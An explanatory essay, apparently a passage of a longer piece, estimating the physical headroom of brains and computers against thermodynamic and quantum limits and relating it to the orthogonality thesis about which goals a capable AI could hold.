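# How far brains and computers are from the physical limits of computation, and what this means for the orthogonality thesis

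## What is physical headroom, and why would it bear on what goals an AI can have?

Computation is a physical process. A chip that adds two numbers and a brain that recognises a face both use energy, give off heat and take time, and the laws of physics set a minimum on the energy and time such work requires. Physical headroom is the gap between that minimum and what a given brain or machine uses. The gap looks large both for the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, and for today's AI chips, which use more energy on comparable work, though its size depends a good deal on what one counts.

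Physical headroom matters to engineers because it limits how much better hardware could become, and it also matters in a dispute about the goals of AI. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the risks of advanced AI, defend the *orthogonality thesis*, roughly the view that an AI's intelligence places almost no restriction on its ultimate goals. Critics reply that finite energy, memory and time restrict which goals a mind can have. If they are right, physical headroom is evidence about which goals a capable AI could have, and so about whether an AI might skillfully pursue something worthless or harmful.

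### Units, and headroom as a ratio

The *joule* is the standard unit of energy. Lifting an apple by a metre takes about a joule (EBSCO). The *watt* measures power, the rate at which energy flows, and equals one joule per second. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, a preprint on how much machine thinking a civilisation's energy could support, Sharma (2026) compares the brain's 20 watts to the draw of a dim incandescent bulb.

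Computer scientists measure computing work in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Dividing a machine's FLOP/s by its power in watts gives its energy efficiency in *FLOP per joule*. A chip that sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 1,000 watts delivers 10¹² FLOP per joule, which Sharma takes as a defensible figure for AI hardware under real workloads in 2026.

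These quantities span such a wide range that a factor of two hardly matters, so people compare them in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten. Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, about the ratio of eleven and a half days to one second.

Headroom, then, is a ratio:

*headroom = FLOP per joule that a limit allows ÷ FLOP per joule that a given brain or machine achieves*

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates the physical headroom in chips' energy efficiency. It puts current chips at about 10¹³ FLOP per joule and the ceiling at about 3 × 10¹⁹, which is three million times as high, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude. The ceiling is derived from the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit of information must release.

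The headroom ratio depends on how both its numerator and its denominator are measured. Sharma's denominator, 10¹², is a tenth of Forethought's 10¹³ because data movement, cooling and idle capacity keep real systems well below their manufacturers' peak ratings. Using the lower figure makes the headroom ten times larger, although the physical limit is the same. The numerator depends on which operations are counted. Sharma places the brain roughly six orders of magnitude short of the Landauer limit, but calls the comparison qualitative because that limit counts operations on single bits, and one FLOP takes many of those. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) makes the general point that efficiency comparisons between intelligent systems are meaningful only if they specify the system's boundary, what counts as a cost and the time period.

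### What the orthogonality thesis claims

The standard wording of the orthogonality thesis comes from *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), which says that an agent, however intelligent or unintelligent, could in theory have "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom deliberately defines intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals, and leaves out wisdom and moral insight. He can therefore imagine a superintelligence whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi for ever.

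The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions, mainly concerning resources. Bostrom notes that a very unintelligent system might be unable to hold very complex motivations, because it would need memory to store them and processing power to tie them into its decisions. An agent also has a reason to delete part of its goal if that part takes a lot of memory or processing power and will almost never affect what the agent does. Bostrom treats these exceptions as qualifications to the thesis, but critics use them as the starting point for an objection.

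Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the claim. According to the weak form, for every tractable goal there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that the agent needs no twist, inefficiency or blind spot to keep pursuing the goal. The only difficulty in pursuing it is working out how to achieve it, which is what Yudkowsky means by the goal's *computational tractability*.

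Computing resources matter to the orthogonality thesis because it covers only tractable goals. A problem is tractable, in the ordinary sense, if a realistic amount of computation will solve it. Yudkowsky tests a goal by imagining that aliens pay people to achieve it. If they offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble figuring out how to make a great many, so the goal is tractable, and an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them. Now suppose the aliens pay only if SHA-512, a standard function that scrambles any file into a string of 512 bits, returns zero for a digital description of the entire universe. Nobody would know how to earn the money. Blind search for an input that yields one particular 512-bit output takes about 10¹⁵⁴ attempts, which is far out of reach even with six or seven orders of magnitude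 of headroom. An agent with this goal would fail too, but its failure wouldn't count against the thesis, because the goal itself is intractable.

On Arbital, tractability covers only the search for outward actions that bring about outward results, so the thesis can't be defended by calling a goal "intractable" whenever a mind has trouble holding it. If an agent had special difficulty *remaining* devoted to paperclips, or designing successors that shared the devotion, Yudkowsky would count that as evidence against orthogonality.

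*Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the softer claim that pursuing a goal for its own sake is almost never *much* harder than pursuing it as a means. It argues that whatever machinery could work out how to make tiny titanium cubes for pay could, in another mind, directly steer actions toward making them. According to the supplement, the thesis doesn't cover how easily a developer could train a given goal into an AI.

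"Almost never much harder" allows for a little extra difficulty, and it isn't obvious how much would refute the thesis. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, discussed this in the comments under the Arbital entry. Yudkowsky proposed that orthogonality holds if a paperclip maximiser could be, for example, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equivalent resources. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, in which the gap closes entirely as the agents become more sophisticated. He also thought that talk of "arbitrarily powerful" agents had to be about efficiency, because any physical system probably has limited resources.

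### The argument from limited resources

*Overhead* here means the extra computation an agent needs because it has one goal rather than another. The dispute about headroom runs as follows.

1. Real minds have limited resources.
2. Some goals may cost more than others, either to pursue or simply to represent.
3. If resources are tight, a costly goal may be infeasible for a mind that also has to be highly capable.
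4. If physics leaves vast room, such a mind can pay the extra cost, and the goal is feasible after all.

Physics limits the resources of any agent, and neither side needs to dispute this. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) derives three bounds for any agent that could physically exist: on its memory, on its rate of computing, and on the capacity of the channel between the agent and its surroundings. An agent without these bounds would need infinite energy and size. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's idea that real agents decide with limited information, computation and time. Such an agent generally can't calculate the best policy over all possible futures, so it settles for a course of action that looks adequate. But finite resources aren't necessarily scarce, since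 an agent could have far more than it needs.

The claim that some goals carry overhead is of a different sort. Thermodynamics limits how many operations a joule can power, whatever the operations are for, so a joule allows as many additions for counting paperclips as for counting lives saved. To show that one goal needs more operations than another, someone has to explain what it is for an agent to have a goal, where the goal is stored, and how it connects to everything else the agent does. Those are questions for philosophy and the theory of computation. Bostrom's remark about memory gives one modest case of overhead. Christiano suggested another in the Arbital comments, that systems with more complex goals might have to do at least slightly more work to pursue them, but he conceded that nobody yet has more than a vague picture of how this would happen.

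The last two steps mix the subjects. Whether resources are tight is an empirical matter, of physics and to some extent of economics. Whether tightness would exclude a goal depends on how large the overhead is, and a little algebra helps. Say a capable mind with the cheapest possible goal needs *R* FLOP/s, and a costlier goal multiplies this by *k*. On a power supply of *P* watts, with hardware that delivers *η* FLOP per joule, the costlier mind can run if

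*kR ≤ Pη*

If the less demanding goal already uses all the computation the hardware can deliver, so that *R = Pη*, the hardware can't support any *k* above 1. If efficiency then rises by the full headroom factor *H*, the condition relaxes to *k ≤ H*. With a headroom of a million, the hardware could support a goal that makes all thinking take ten times as much computation, with five orders of magnitude to spare.

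This helps the defender of orthogonality as long as *k* stays constant. If *k* doubles with each step up in the complexity of the agent's problems, a millionfold headroom is used up after about 20 doublings. An agent with enough headroom to pursue a goal may also still be uncompetitive. Yudkowsky's 95% test compares agents with equivalent resources, so an agent with a tenfold overhead fails it however much energy both agents have. Ample headroom therefore bears more directly on the weak form of the thesis, which is about whether such an agent could exist, than on the strong form.

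### Limits in principle, for a technology, and at a date

"The physical limit" on computing can mean any of three things, and the headroom differs greatly depending on which is meant.

A *limit in principle* applies to anything that anyone could ever build under the known laws of physics. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, list the speed of light, the Landauer limit, and bounds on how fast a system can compute and how much information a finite region can hold, all of which would apply to a superintelligence. They warn that the list is little help in predicting whether such a system could do something specific, such as cure ageing. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* likewise treats figures on the Landauer scale as conceptual yardsticks, far beyond current hardware. Forethought's 6.5 orders of magnitude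 of headroom are measured against a limit in principle that applies only to computing that erases information. Reversible computing, which avoids erasure, could conceivably go further.

A *limit for a given technology* applies to only one way of building things. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov 2014) distinguishes such engineering obstacles from fundamental limits and describes one that chipmakers overcame. They print circuits with light, and diffraction seems to rule out features smaller than about the wavelength divided by 2.8, or 69 nanometres for the industry's 193-nanometre lasers. Manufacturers still used those lasers to make the 45- and 22-nanometre generations of chips, partly by shifting the edges of the printing masks to compensate for the blur. Forethought cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the energy efficiency of the present chip paradigm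 can improve roughly 200-fold, a little over two orders of magnitude. The Landauer-based ceiling is about four orders of magnitude beyond that, a range that today's kind of chip can't reach but that thermodynamics leaves open to some other kind.

Designs for minds also have technology limits. For example, AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent, can only be given goals that are functions of its own sense data, such as a reward signal. Arbital acknowledges this limit but does not treat it as a problem for the orthogonality thesis, because a restriction on one architecture does not restrict other designs.

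A *limit at a given date* reflects what factories, power stations and programmers have supplied by then. For someone confined to the hardware of 2026, the headroom in energy efficiency is small, because on Sharma's figures real workloads run roughly an order of magnitude below the peak rating of the newest chips at 8-bit precision. But such limits change quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning physical computation multiplied by the gain from better software, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply a 1.5-fold yearly gain in hardware per dollar, a 2.5-fold rise in spending and a threefold gain from algorithms. At that pace, a project that has a thousandth of the effective compute it needs would have enough in three years. Forecasts can also be too optimistic. Markov recalls that the semiconductor industry's roadmap once projected 10-gigahertz processors for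 a generation of chips that ran at 3 to 4.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) makes a similar distinction in a mathematical model of AI speeding up AI research. In the model, progress becomes harder as capability nears the frontier of the current research paradigm, but a scientific advance can push that frontier outwards. Physical infrastructure separately limits how much capability anyone can deploy.

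Which headroom matters depends on the claim at issue. The weak form of orthogonality concerns possible designs, so only physical limits that hold in principle could count against it. Someone arguing only that computationally demanding goals won't turn up in AI systems in the next few years can fairly cite the state of chip manufacturing. That narrower claim could be true without refuting Bostrom's thesis, since he expressly denied that a logically possible pairing of intelligence and goal must be easy to build in practice. Evidence that today's data centres have little headroom doesn't support a conclusion about every mind that could exist.

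## What do thermodynamics and quantum mechanics allow?

Thermodynamics sets the minimum heat a computer gives off when it discards information. Quantum mechanics limits how fast a physical system can change. A third limit, which involves gravity, is on how much information fits in a given space. For systems like brains and chips, the heat limit is by far the tightest.

### The heat of erasing a bit

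In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat. Here *T* is the temperature in kelvin, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, which converts temperature into energy. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature:

*kT ln 2 = 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, or 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule*

The Landauer limit is the minimum heat a computer must release to erase a bit. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains that the limit follows from the microscopic laws of physics, which never merge two different states into one. Resetting a bit turns both of its possible values into 0, so the information about its old value must move elsewhere. If it moves to another readable bit, the computer hasn't erased it. If it goes into the random motion of molecules, entropy rises by at least *k* ln 2, which means at least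 *kT* ln 2 of heat at temperature *T*.

The limit therefore applies only to operations that discard information. John von Neumann was wrong to speculate in the 1950s that every logical operation must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone can recover the input from the output, and in principle the gate needn't release any heat. An AND gate does lose information, because three different pairs of inputs produce an output of 0.

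Landauer's formula covers the simple case of a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute described the modern version in an interview summarised by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (*A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020). The minimum energy is *kT* multiplied by the drop in entropy, where entropy measures uncertainty about the machine's state. A bit that is already 0 in 99 cases out of 100 has only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty, so the minimum energy to reset it is about a twelfth of Landauer's figure. Real devices use more than the minimum, for instance because they run fast.

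### From erasures to arithmetic

To turn erasures per joule into FLOP per joule, one needs the number of bits that each operation erases. Forethought reasons that an operation at 8-bit precision takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it loses about 8 bits. Adding a little for intermediate results gives about 10, hence its ceiling of roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. In general, with *b* erasures per operation,

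*ceiling = 3.5 × 10²⁰ ÷ b FLOP per joule*

The figure of 10 erasures assumes that the hardware erases few intermediate bits. At 16-bit precision, the same reasoning gives about 20 erasures and half the ceiling. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers by the schoolbook method means forming 64 one-bit products and then adding them. A circuit that erased a few bits at each stage might erase 300 in all, which would lower the ceiling to about 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule.

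But *b* could also be below 10. A neural network keeps its weights after using them, and multiplying a number by a known weight loses little information beyond rounding, since dividing by the weight recovers the number. At one erasure per operation, the ceiling is 3.5 × 10²⁰. Current chips are about 5 orders of magnitude below the ceiling if each operation takes 300 erasures, and 7.5 below it if each takes one. Forethought's figure of 6.5 is towards the upper end of that range.

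### Why a colder computer doesn't escape

Cooling a chip below room temperature doesn't reduce the minimum energy needed to erase a bit once refrigeration is included. The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so a chip at 3 kelvin could erase a bit with a hundredth of the energy it needs at 300 kelvin, but a refrigerator has to keep it cold. Moving heat *Q* from a chip at temperature *T*c to surroundings at *T*h takes work of at least *Q*(*T*h/*T*c − 1), which brings the total energy to *Q* × *T*h/*T*c. At the Landauer limit, *Q* = *kT*c ln 2, so the total is *kT*h ln 2, the same as the minimum energy for erasing the bit at room temperature. Real refrigerators need more work than this minimum.

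Cooling helps only where the surroundings are cold, as in deep space, where the background is about 2.7 kelvin. The bound there is about a hundred times lower, but cold objects radiate very little heat. A square metre of ideal radiator gives off about 460 watts at 300 kelvin and less than five millionths of a watt at 3 kelvin. A 20-watt computer in space would need several square kilometres of radiator to run at 3 kelvin.

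### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit doesn't apply to a computer that never erases information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done entirely with reversible operations, whose inputs can be worked out from their outputs. A standard example is the Toffoli gate, which takes three bits and outputs three. It leaves the first two unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the first two, and no information is lost because the gate also outputs those two bits.

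The obvious difficulty is that a long calculation piles up intermediate results. Bennett's remedy has three steps:

1. Run the calculation with reversible gates, keeping every intermediate result.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory.
3. Run the whole calculation backwards, which returns the working memory to its blank starting state without erasing it.

This roughly doubles the number of steps, and the working memory grows with the length of the calculation. Bennett later found a scheme that clears the record in stages, so memory grows much more slowly, but it takes still more steps. A physical process also approaches zero waste heat only as it slows down. In simple models, the heat per operation is inversely proportional to the time the operation takes.

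Wolpert doubts that reversible computing saves energy. In Open Philanthropy's notes, he objects that anyone who wants to reuse the computer must erase everything it stored along the way, as well as the original input, which cancels the savings. He is right about the input, but the rest seems too strong, because running the calculation backwards returns the working memory to its initial state without erasing anything. Suppose a program performs 10¹⁵ operations on a million bits of input and returns a million bits of output. A conventional machine at 10 erasures per operation erases 10¹⁶ bits. A reversible one has at most two million bits left to erase at the end, fewer by a factor of five billion. So reversible computing does away with the limit on operations per joule in principle, although erasing inputs and outputs still takes energy. Whether anyone can build such hardware competitively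 is an engineering question.

### How fast a given amount of energy can compute

Even a machine that gives off no heat can't run infinitely fast. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, asked how quickly a quantum system can pass from one state to another that a measurement could reliably tell apart from it. A quantum state combines components of different energies, and each component's phase turns at a rate proportional to its energy. The state becomes fully distinct from its starting point only when the phases have moved far enough out of step. With average energy *E* above the lowest available level, this takes at least *h*/4*E*, where *h* is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The maximum rate is therefore

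*4E/h, or 6 × 10³³ steps per second for each joule held*

A system reaches this rate when it flips back and forth between two states. Over a long sequence of different states, the maximum rate is half that. An older bound depended on the spread of the system's energy, which left open whether a system with low average energy and a huge spread could go faster. Margolus and Levitin ruled that out, and *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* (Levitin and Toffoli, 2009) showed that the two bounds together cannot be made tighter.

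The Landauer limit concerns energy spent, which leaves the machine as heat, whereas the Margolus–Levitin limit concerns energy held in the machine, which can stay there and drive the next step. Lloyd describes a logic gate as borrowing energy from a battery and returning it when the operation is over. Dividing 6 × 10³³ by a chip's FLOP per joule therefore gives a meaningless ratio, because the first figure is operations per second per joule held and the second is operations per joule spent.

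Lloyd applied the limit to an imaginary "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. It contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by *E = mc²*, so it could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Splitting the work among many processors doesn't change this total, because each gets a smaller share of the energy and runs proportionally slower. Hans-Joachim Bremermann had earlier proposed a limit of *c²/h*, or 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram, exactly a quarter of Lloyd's figure. Bremermann's number has held up better than his argument for it, which critics said misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time.

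The ultimate laptop is not a practical design. To use all its energy, it would have to turn its matter into radiation at more than half a billion kelvin, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. It would also need to correct errors, which means erasing bits. Even with only one error in ten billion operations, Lloyd finds that 4 × 10²⁶ watts would have to flow through it, about the power output of the Sun. For a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores a bit on each atomic nucleus, he estimates about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Today's computers are far below even that. One reason, according to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025), is that each logic gate in a conventional computer moves millions of electrons.

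Physicists don't agree that energy alone caps the speed of computing. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) constructed a quantum system that carries out *G* logic gates while passing through only about three fully distinct states, however large *G* is. The system's internal clock is spread over many steps at once, so the timing of any particular gate is very uncertain, but the gates still operate in the right order. The ratio of computing speed to energy grows without limit as *G* grows. Jordan concludes that a real cap needs further assumptions about how densely a machine can pack information and how fast signals can travel, and the review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) repeats the point. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, by contrast, derives bounds stricter than Lloyd's, by three orders of magnitude for parallel computing and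 nine for serial. Even with these corrections, the limits are far above anything a brain or a chip does.

### How much a given space can store

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a cap on the information inside any region of finite size and energy. For a sphere of radius *R* containing energy *E*, it is

*bits stored ≤ 2πRE ÷ (ħc ln 2)*

where *ħ* is *h*/2π. This comes to about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits for each kilogram of mass and metre of radius. Only a black hole reaches the cap, and since a one-kilogram black hole is minute, it stores just 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits. Spread over a litre, the same kilogram could hold about 2 × 10³¹ bits on Lloyd's estimate, eleven orders of magnitude below Bekenstein's cap for that volume. With one bit on each nucleus of ordinary matter it would hold about 10²⁵.

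### The limits applied to one device

A device that draws 20 watts, has a mass of 1.4 kilograms and works at 300 kelvin is close to a human brain in power, mass and temperature. If it has the density of water, it fits into a sphere with a radius of about 7 centimetres.

| Limit | Formula | What it restricts | Maximum for this device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer | power ÷ (*kT* ln 2) | bits erased per second | 7 × 10²¹ |
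| Margolus–Levitin | 4*mc²*/*h* | steps between distinct states per second | 7.6 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Bremermann | *mc²*/*h* | bits processed per second | 1.9 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Bekenstein | 2π*Rmc*/(*ħ* ln 2) | bits stored | 2.5 × 10⁴² |

At 10 erasures per operation, the Landauer row corresponds to 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The quantum speed limit is 29 orders of magnitude above the Landauer limit, but that figure counts the energy in the device's own mass, which no brain or chip can compute with. If the device held only 20 joules in its working parts, one second's supply of power, the quantum limit would be 1.2 × 10³⁵ steps per second, still 13 orders of magnitude above the Landauer limit. The two limits would be equal only if the energy in the working parts fell to about a trillionth of a joule.

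The limit on storage is no closer to constraining the device. At the Landauer rate, the device would need about 11 trillion years to overwrite the largest memory the Bekenstein bound allows once.

Heat is the main limit for a conventional computer. A reversible computer would avoid the limit in the first row of the table for most of its operations, but friction and error correction would constrain it long before the quantum limits did.

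### Do learning algorithms have a higher floor?

The figure of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule comes from counting erasures one operation at a time. Physicists have recently begun to calculate the minimum energy that whole algorithms need, using stochastic thermodynamics, the study of heat and information in systems far from equilibrium. So far their results haven't raised this minimum much, and in some cases have lowered it.

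*The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (2026), by D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues, calculates the minimum energy a machine needs to fit a straight line through the origin to *n* data points, keep only the slope and reset everything else. The minimum is *kT* ln 2 for each bit by which the entropy of the data exceeds that of the slope. For normally distributed data, a number stored with *p* bits of precision carries about *p* + 2.46 bits of entropy, so a data point made up of two standard 32-bit numbers (*p* = 24) carries about 52 bits. Because the slope is a single number, the minimum energy soon becomes proportional to the amount of data. The pattern is the same when the machine fits the line by stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method behind most AI training.

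Fitting the line exactly takes about four operations per data point (two multiplications and two additions), so 52 bits per point is about 13 erasures per operation. For 8-bit numbers with four bits of precision, the same formula gives about 3. The floor for a whole algorithm is therefore roughly equal to or somewhat below Forethought's rough assumption of 10.

*Mismatch cost*, a form of waste analysed by Wolpert and Artemy Kolchinsky, could raise the floor. A physical device wastes the least energy on one particular distribution of inputs. On any other distribution it wastes more, and the extra amount depends on how much the computation shrinks the difference between the two distributions. D'Ambrosia and colleagues give a method for putting a lower bound on mismatch cost in regression, but they can't supply a number because it depends on the details of the hardware. The number could be large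 for some machines, but that would be a property of those machines and not of regression.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* derives a limit on learning in general, measured as the number of new bits about its environment that an agent stores in its internal state. An agent that keeps reusing the same memory can gain at most one bit for every *kT* ln 2 of heat. At room temperature this is 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule, the same as the Landauer limit. The bound fails if someone supplies blank memory from outside and doesn't count the energy needed to prepare it. It puts no new cap on FLOP per joule, because an agent could do any amount of reversible calculation for each bit it learns.

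The largest change to the energy floor comes from Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks*. He imagines a neural network built as an elastic object, in which each layer pulls the next towards the correct output. Once the input is set, the network relaxes into the answer. Erasing a digital bit means forcing a system from one of its two long-lived states into the other, but the elastic network has only one resting state for each input, so there is nothing to erase. If the input changes slowly enough, running the network uses no energy. At the fastest useful speed, it uses about *kT* for each dimension of the widest layer, however many weights the network has.

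Tkachenko compares the energy needed to produce one token, a word or piece of a word, with a language model of 65 billion parameters:

- about 1 joule on current hardware
- about 10⁻⁸ joules at the Landauer limit for 16-bit digital arithmetic
- about 10⁻¹⁴ joules for the ideal elastic network at full speed

Learning is different, because setting the weights takes a few *kT* of energy per parameter, however slowly it is done. This energy is needed only once, and for a model with 671 billion parameters it comes to around a hundred-millionth of a joule for the entire training run.

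These energy figures assume an ideal material. Tkachenko tested the theory by simulating a network of 1,510 parameters that reads handwritten digits. When the network ran slowly, its energy use came within four per cent of the predicted minimum. The theory doesn't cover attention, a central component of today's language models, and it leaves out the energy needed to hold the weights in place, convert data and correct errors. Tkachenko says energy uses like these dominate in real machines today.

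## How much computation does the brain get from 20 watts?

At room temperature, the Landauer limit allows a device running on 20 watts, as the brain does, about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second. Physiologists can measure the brain's energy use fairly well, but nobody can directly measure its rate of computation, and plausible estimates of that rate span four orders of magnitude.

### Where the energy goes

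The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its resting energy. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of cognition*, put the brain's power at about 17 watts, while *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* uses 12. The usual round figure of 20 watts is accurate enough here, because how much computation the brain does is far more uncertain than how much power it uses.

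Nearly all this energy comes from glucose, which cells break down to make ATP, a molecule that carries energy within the cell. Much of the ATP powers pumps in the membranes of neurons, which push sodium ions out and bring potassium ions in. This leaves the inside of the cell at a negative voltage. A neuron signals by opening channels that let ions flow back. If the voltage rises far enough, the neuron fires a *spike*, a brief electrical pulse that runs along its output fibre, the axon, to its *synapses*, the junctions with other neurons. There the spike releases chemicals that open channels in the receiving cell. The pumps must then restore the ion balance in both cells. Ions also leak through the membrane when a neuron is silent, so the pumps run constantly.

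In grey matter, which holds the cell bodies and most synapses, Jamadar and colleagues attribute about 70% of energy use to signalling. This includes 49% for synaptic transmission and 9% for spikes, with the rest used for calcium flows and recycling the chemical messengers. Maintaining the resting voltage takes another 20% and general upkeep 11%. In white matter, which consists mainly of long-distance axons, signalling takes only 18% and maintaining the resting voltage takes 58%.

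These shares depend on models as well as measurements. The same review reports a budget for rodent grey matter that assigns 47% to spikes. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) estimates that synapses often use 90% or more of the energy in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Signalling uses most of grey matter's energy in all of these budgets, but the split between spikes and synapses remains uncertain.

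### Communication and computation

Signalling includes sending information and computing with it. William Levy and Victoria Calvert separated the two in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (2021). They started from the brain's glucose supply, subtracted the energy cells lose as heat when making ATP, and divided the cortex's ATP among its processes. In their accounting, computation includes only the ion flows by which a neuron adds up its inputs on the way to firing. Communication includes sending spikes along axons and releasing transmitter.

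Levy and Calvert estimate that computation in the cortex takes about 0.1 watts and communication about 3.5 watts. Most of the brain's 20 watts goes to heat, upkeep and other parts of the brain. They also found that a neuron computes with about 10⁸ times more energy than the physical minimum, which bears on whether the brain is near the Landauer limit.

The ratio of 35 depends on what counts as computation. Someone who thinks that a synapse computes when it adjusts how much transmitter to release would count some of the 3.5 watts as computation rather than communication. But the general pattern, that communication uses much more energy than computation, helps explain how the brain is built. Jamadar and colleagues argue that neurons fire sparsely and have mostly short connections because long-range communication takes so much energy.

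### Hard thinking uses little extra energy

Citing earlier work, Jamadar and colleagues report that a demanding task raises the brain's glucose consumption by only about 5% over rest, which is less than a watt. Researchers can track such changes by injecting a radioactive form of glucose that cells can only partly break down, then using a PET scanner to see where it collects. Regions engaged in the task use more energy, while a set of regions that is more active at rest uses relatively less, so part of the change is a shift in energy use from some regions to others.

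It makes sense to divide the brain's computation by all 20 watts, not only the extra watt it uses during a task, because the other 19 aren't simply wasted. A resting brain still consolidates memories and, according to *Neuroscience of Behavior*, maintains plans, predictions and goals that have no outward effect yet. Jamadar and colleagues also describe a theoretical argument that steady background activity keeps neurons ready to respond, so a quieter brain would save energy but start each task slowly. If that is right, the extra watt produces useful thought only because the brain is already using the other 19.

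### Why a brain has no single rate of operations

A chip's designers know what counts as an operation because they built the circuits that perform it, but we have no list of operations for the brain. *Quantifying Resource Use in Computations* (2009) notes that the relevant unit could be the cell, the synapse or even the receptor, and each choice gives a different count. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* warns that assigning FLOP/s to a nervous system is at least nontrivial and might be a mismeasurement.

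Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, avoids this problem by asking instead how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task a human brain can, given the right software. Similarly, you can ask how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge that does the same job as a steel one, even though it isn't useful to ask how many bricks the steel bridge "equals". The FLOP/s figure needn't describe anything the brain does, and it isn't a minimum either, since someone might find a design that needs fewer.

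### Four ways to estimate it

Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy and considered four methods.

The *mechanistic method* estimates what it would take to model the brain's signalling closely enough to reproduce its abilities. Its core is a multiplication:

*FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike*

Most estimates put the number of synapses in the brain between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵, and the brain's energy supply gives some reason to prefer the lower end. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse* calculates that a synapse in the primate cortex uses 160,000 to 280,000 ATP molecules a second. At about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per molecule, 10¹⁴ such synapses would need roughly 2 watts of ATP. A brain with 10¹⁵ synapses would need nearly 20 watts for them, more than it has left after the energy lost in making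 ATP, unless synapses outside the cortex use much less energy.

Energy also limits how often neurons fire. Some can fire more than 100 times per second, and older estimates of the brain's computing power often assumed an average near that rate. But Carlsmith cites a calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in the cortex would use more energy than the entire brain normally does. He settles on an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second.

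The last factor is the least certain. In the simplest model, a spike arriving at a synapse changes the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, the synapse's *weight*. One addition captures that, so the cost is 1 FLOP. A more detailed model would follow how the receiving channels open and close over some 20 milliseconds, for which one engineer budgets 40 FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100, to leave room for whatever else matters. The two ends are then:

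- low: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s
- high: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

A model must also work out when each neuron fires. This could add a lot of computation, even though there are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, because a simulation may have to update every neuron at every time step, whether or not a spike arrives. For 10¹¹ neurons, a bare threshold rule updated every 10 milliseconds takes 10¹³ FLOP/s. A compact model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes about 10¹⁵, and the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how ion channels produce a spike, take about 10¹⁷. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley equations are probably more detailed than necessary.

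He makes a separate allowance of up to 100 FLOP per spike for learning and leaves the total range unchanged. One common way of training artificial networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them, and many changes in the brain, such as growing new synapses, are too rare to add much. He also expects the brain's other signals to add little computation. Hormone-like chemicals spread slowly and reach whole groups of cells. Glia, the non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, but each uses far less energy.

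The *functional method* starts with a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, and scales up the computation the machine needs. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that 10⁹ calculations a second would reproduce the work of the retina, and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because the retina may be a poor sample of the brain, and because it is hard to tell whether a program that recognises images does everything the visual cortex does. Some recent neural-network models of retinal cells also imply much higher figures than Moravec's.

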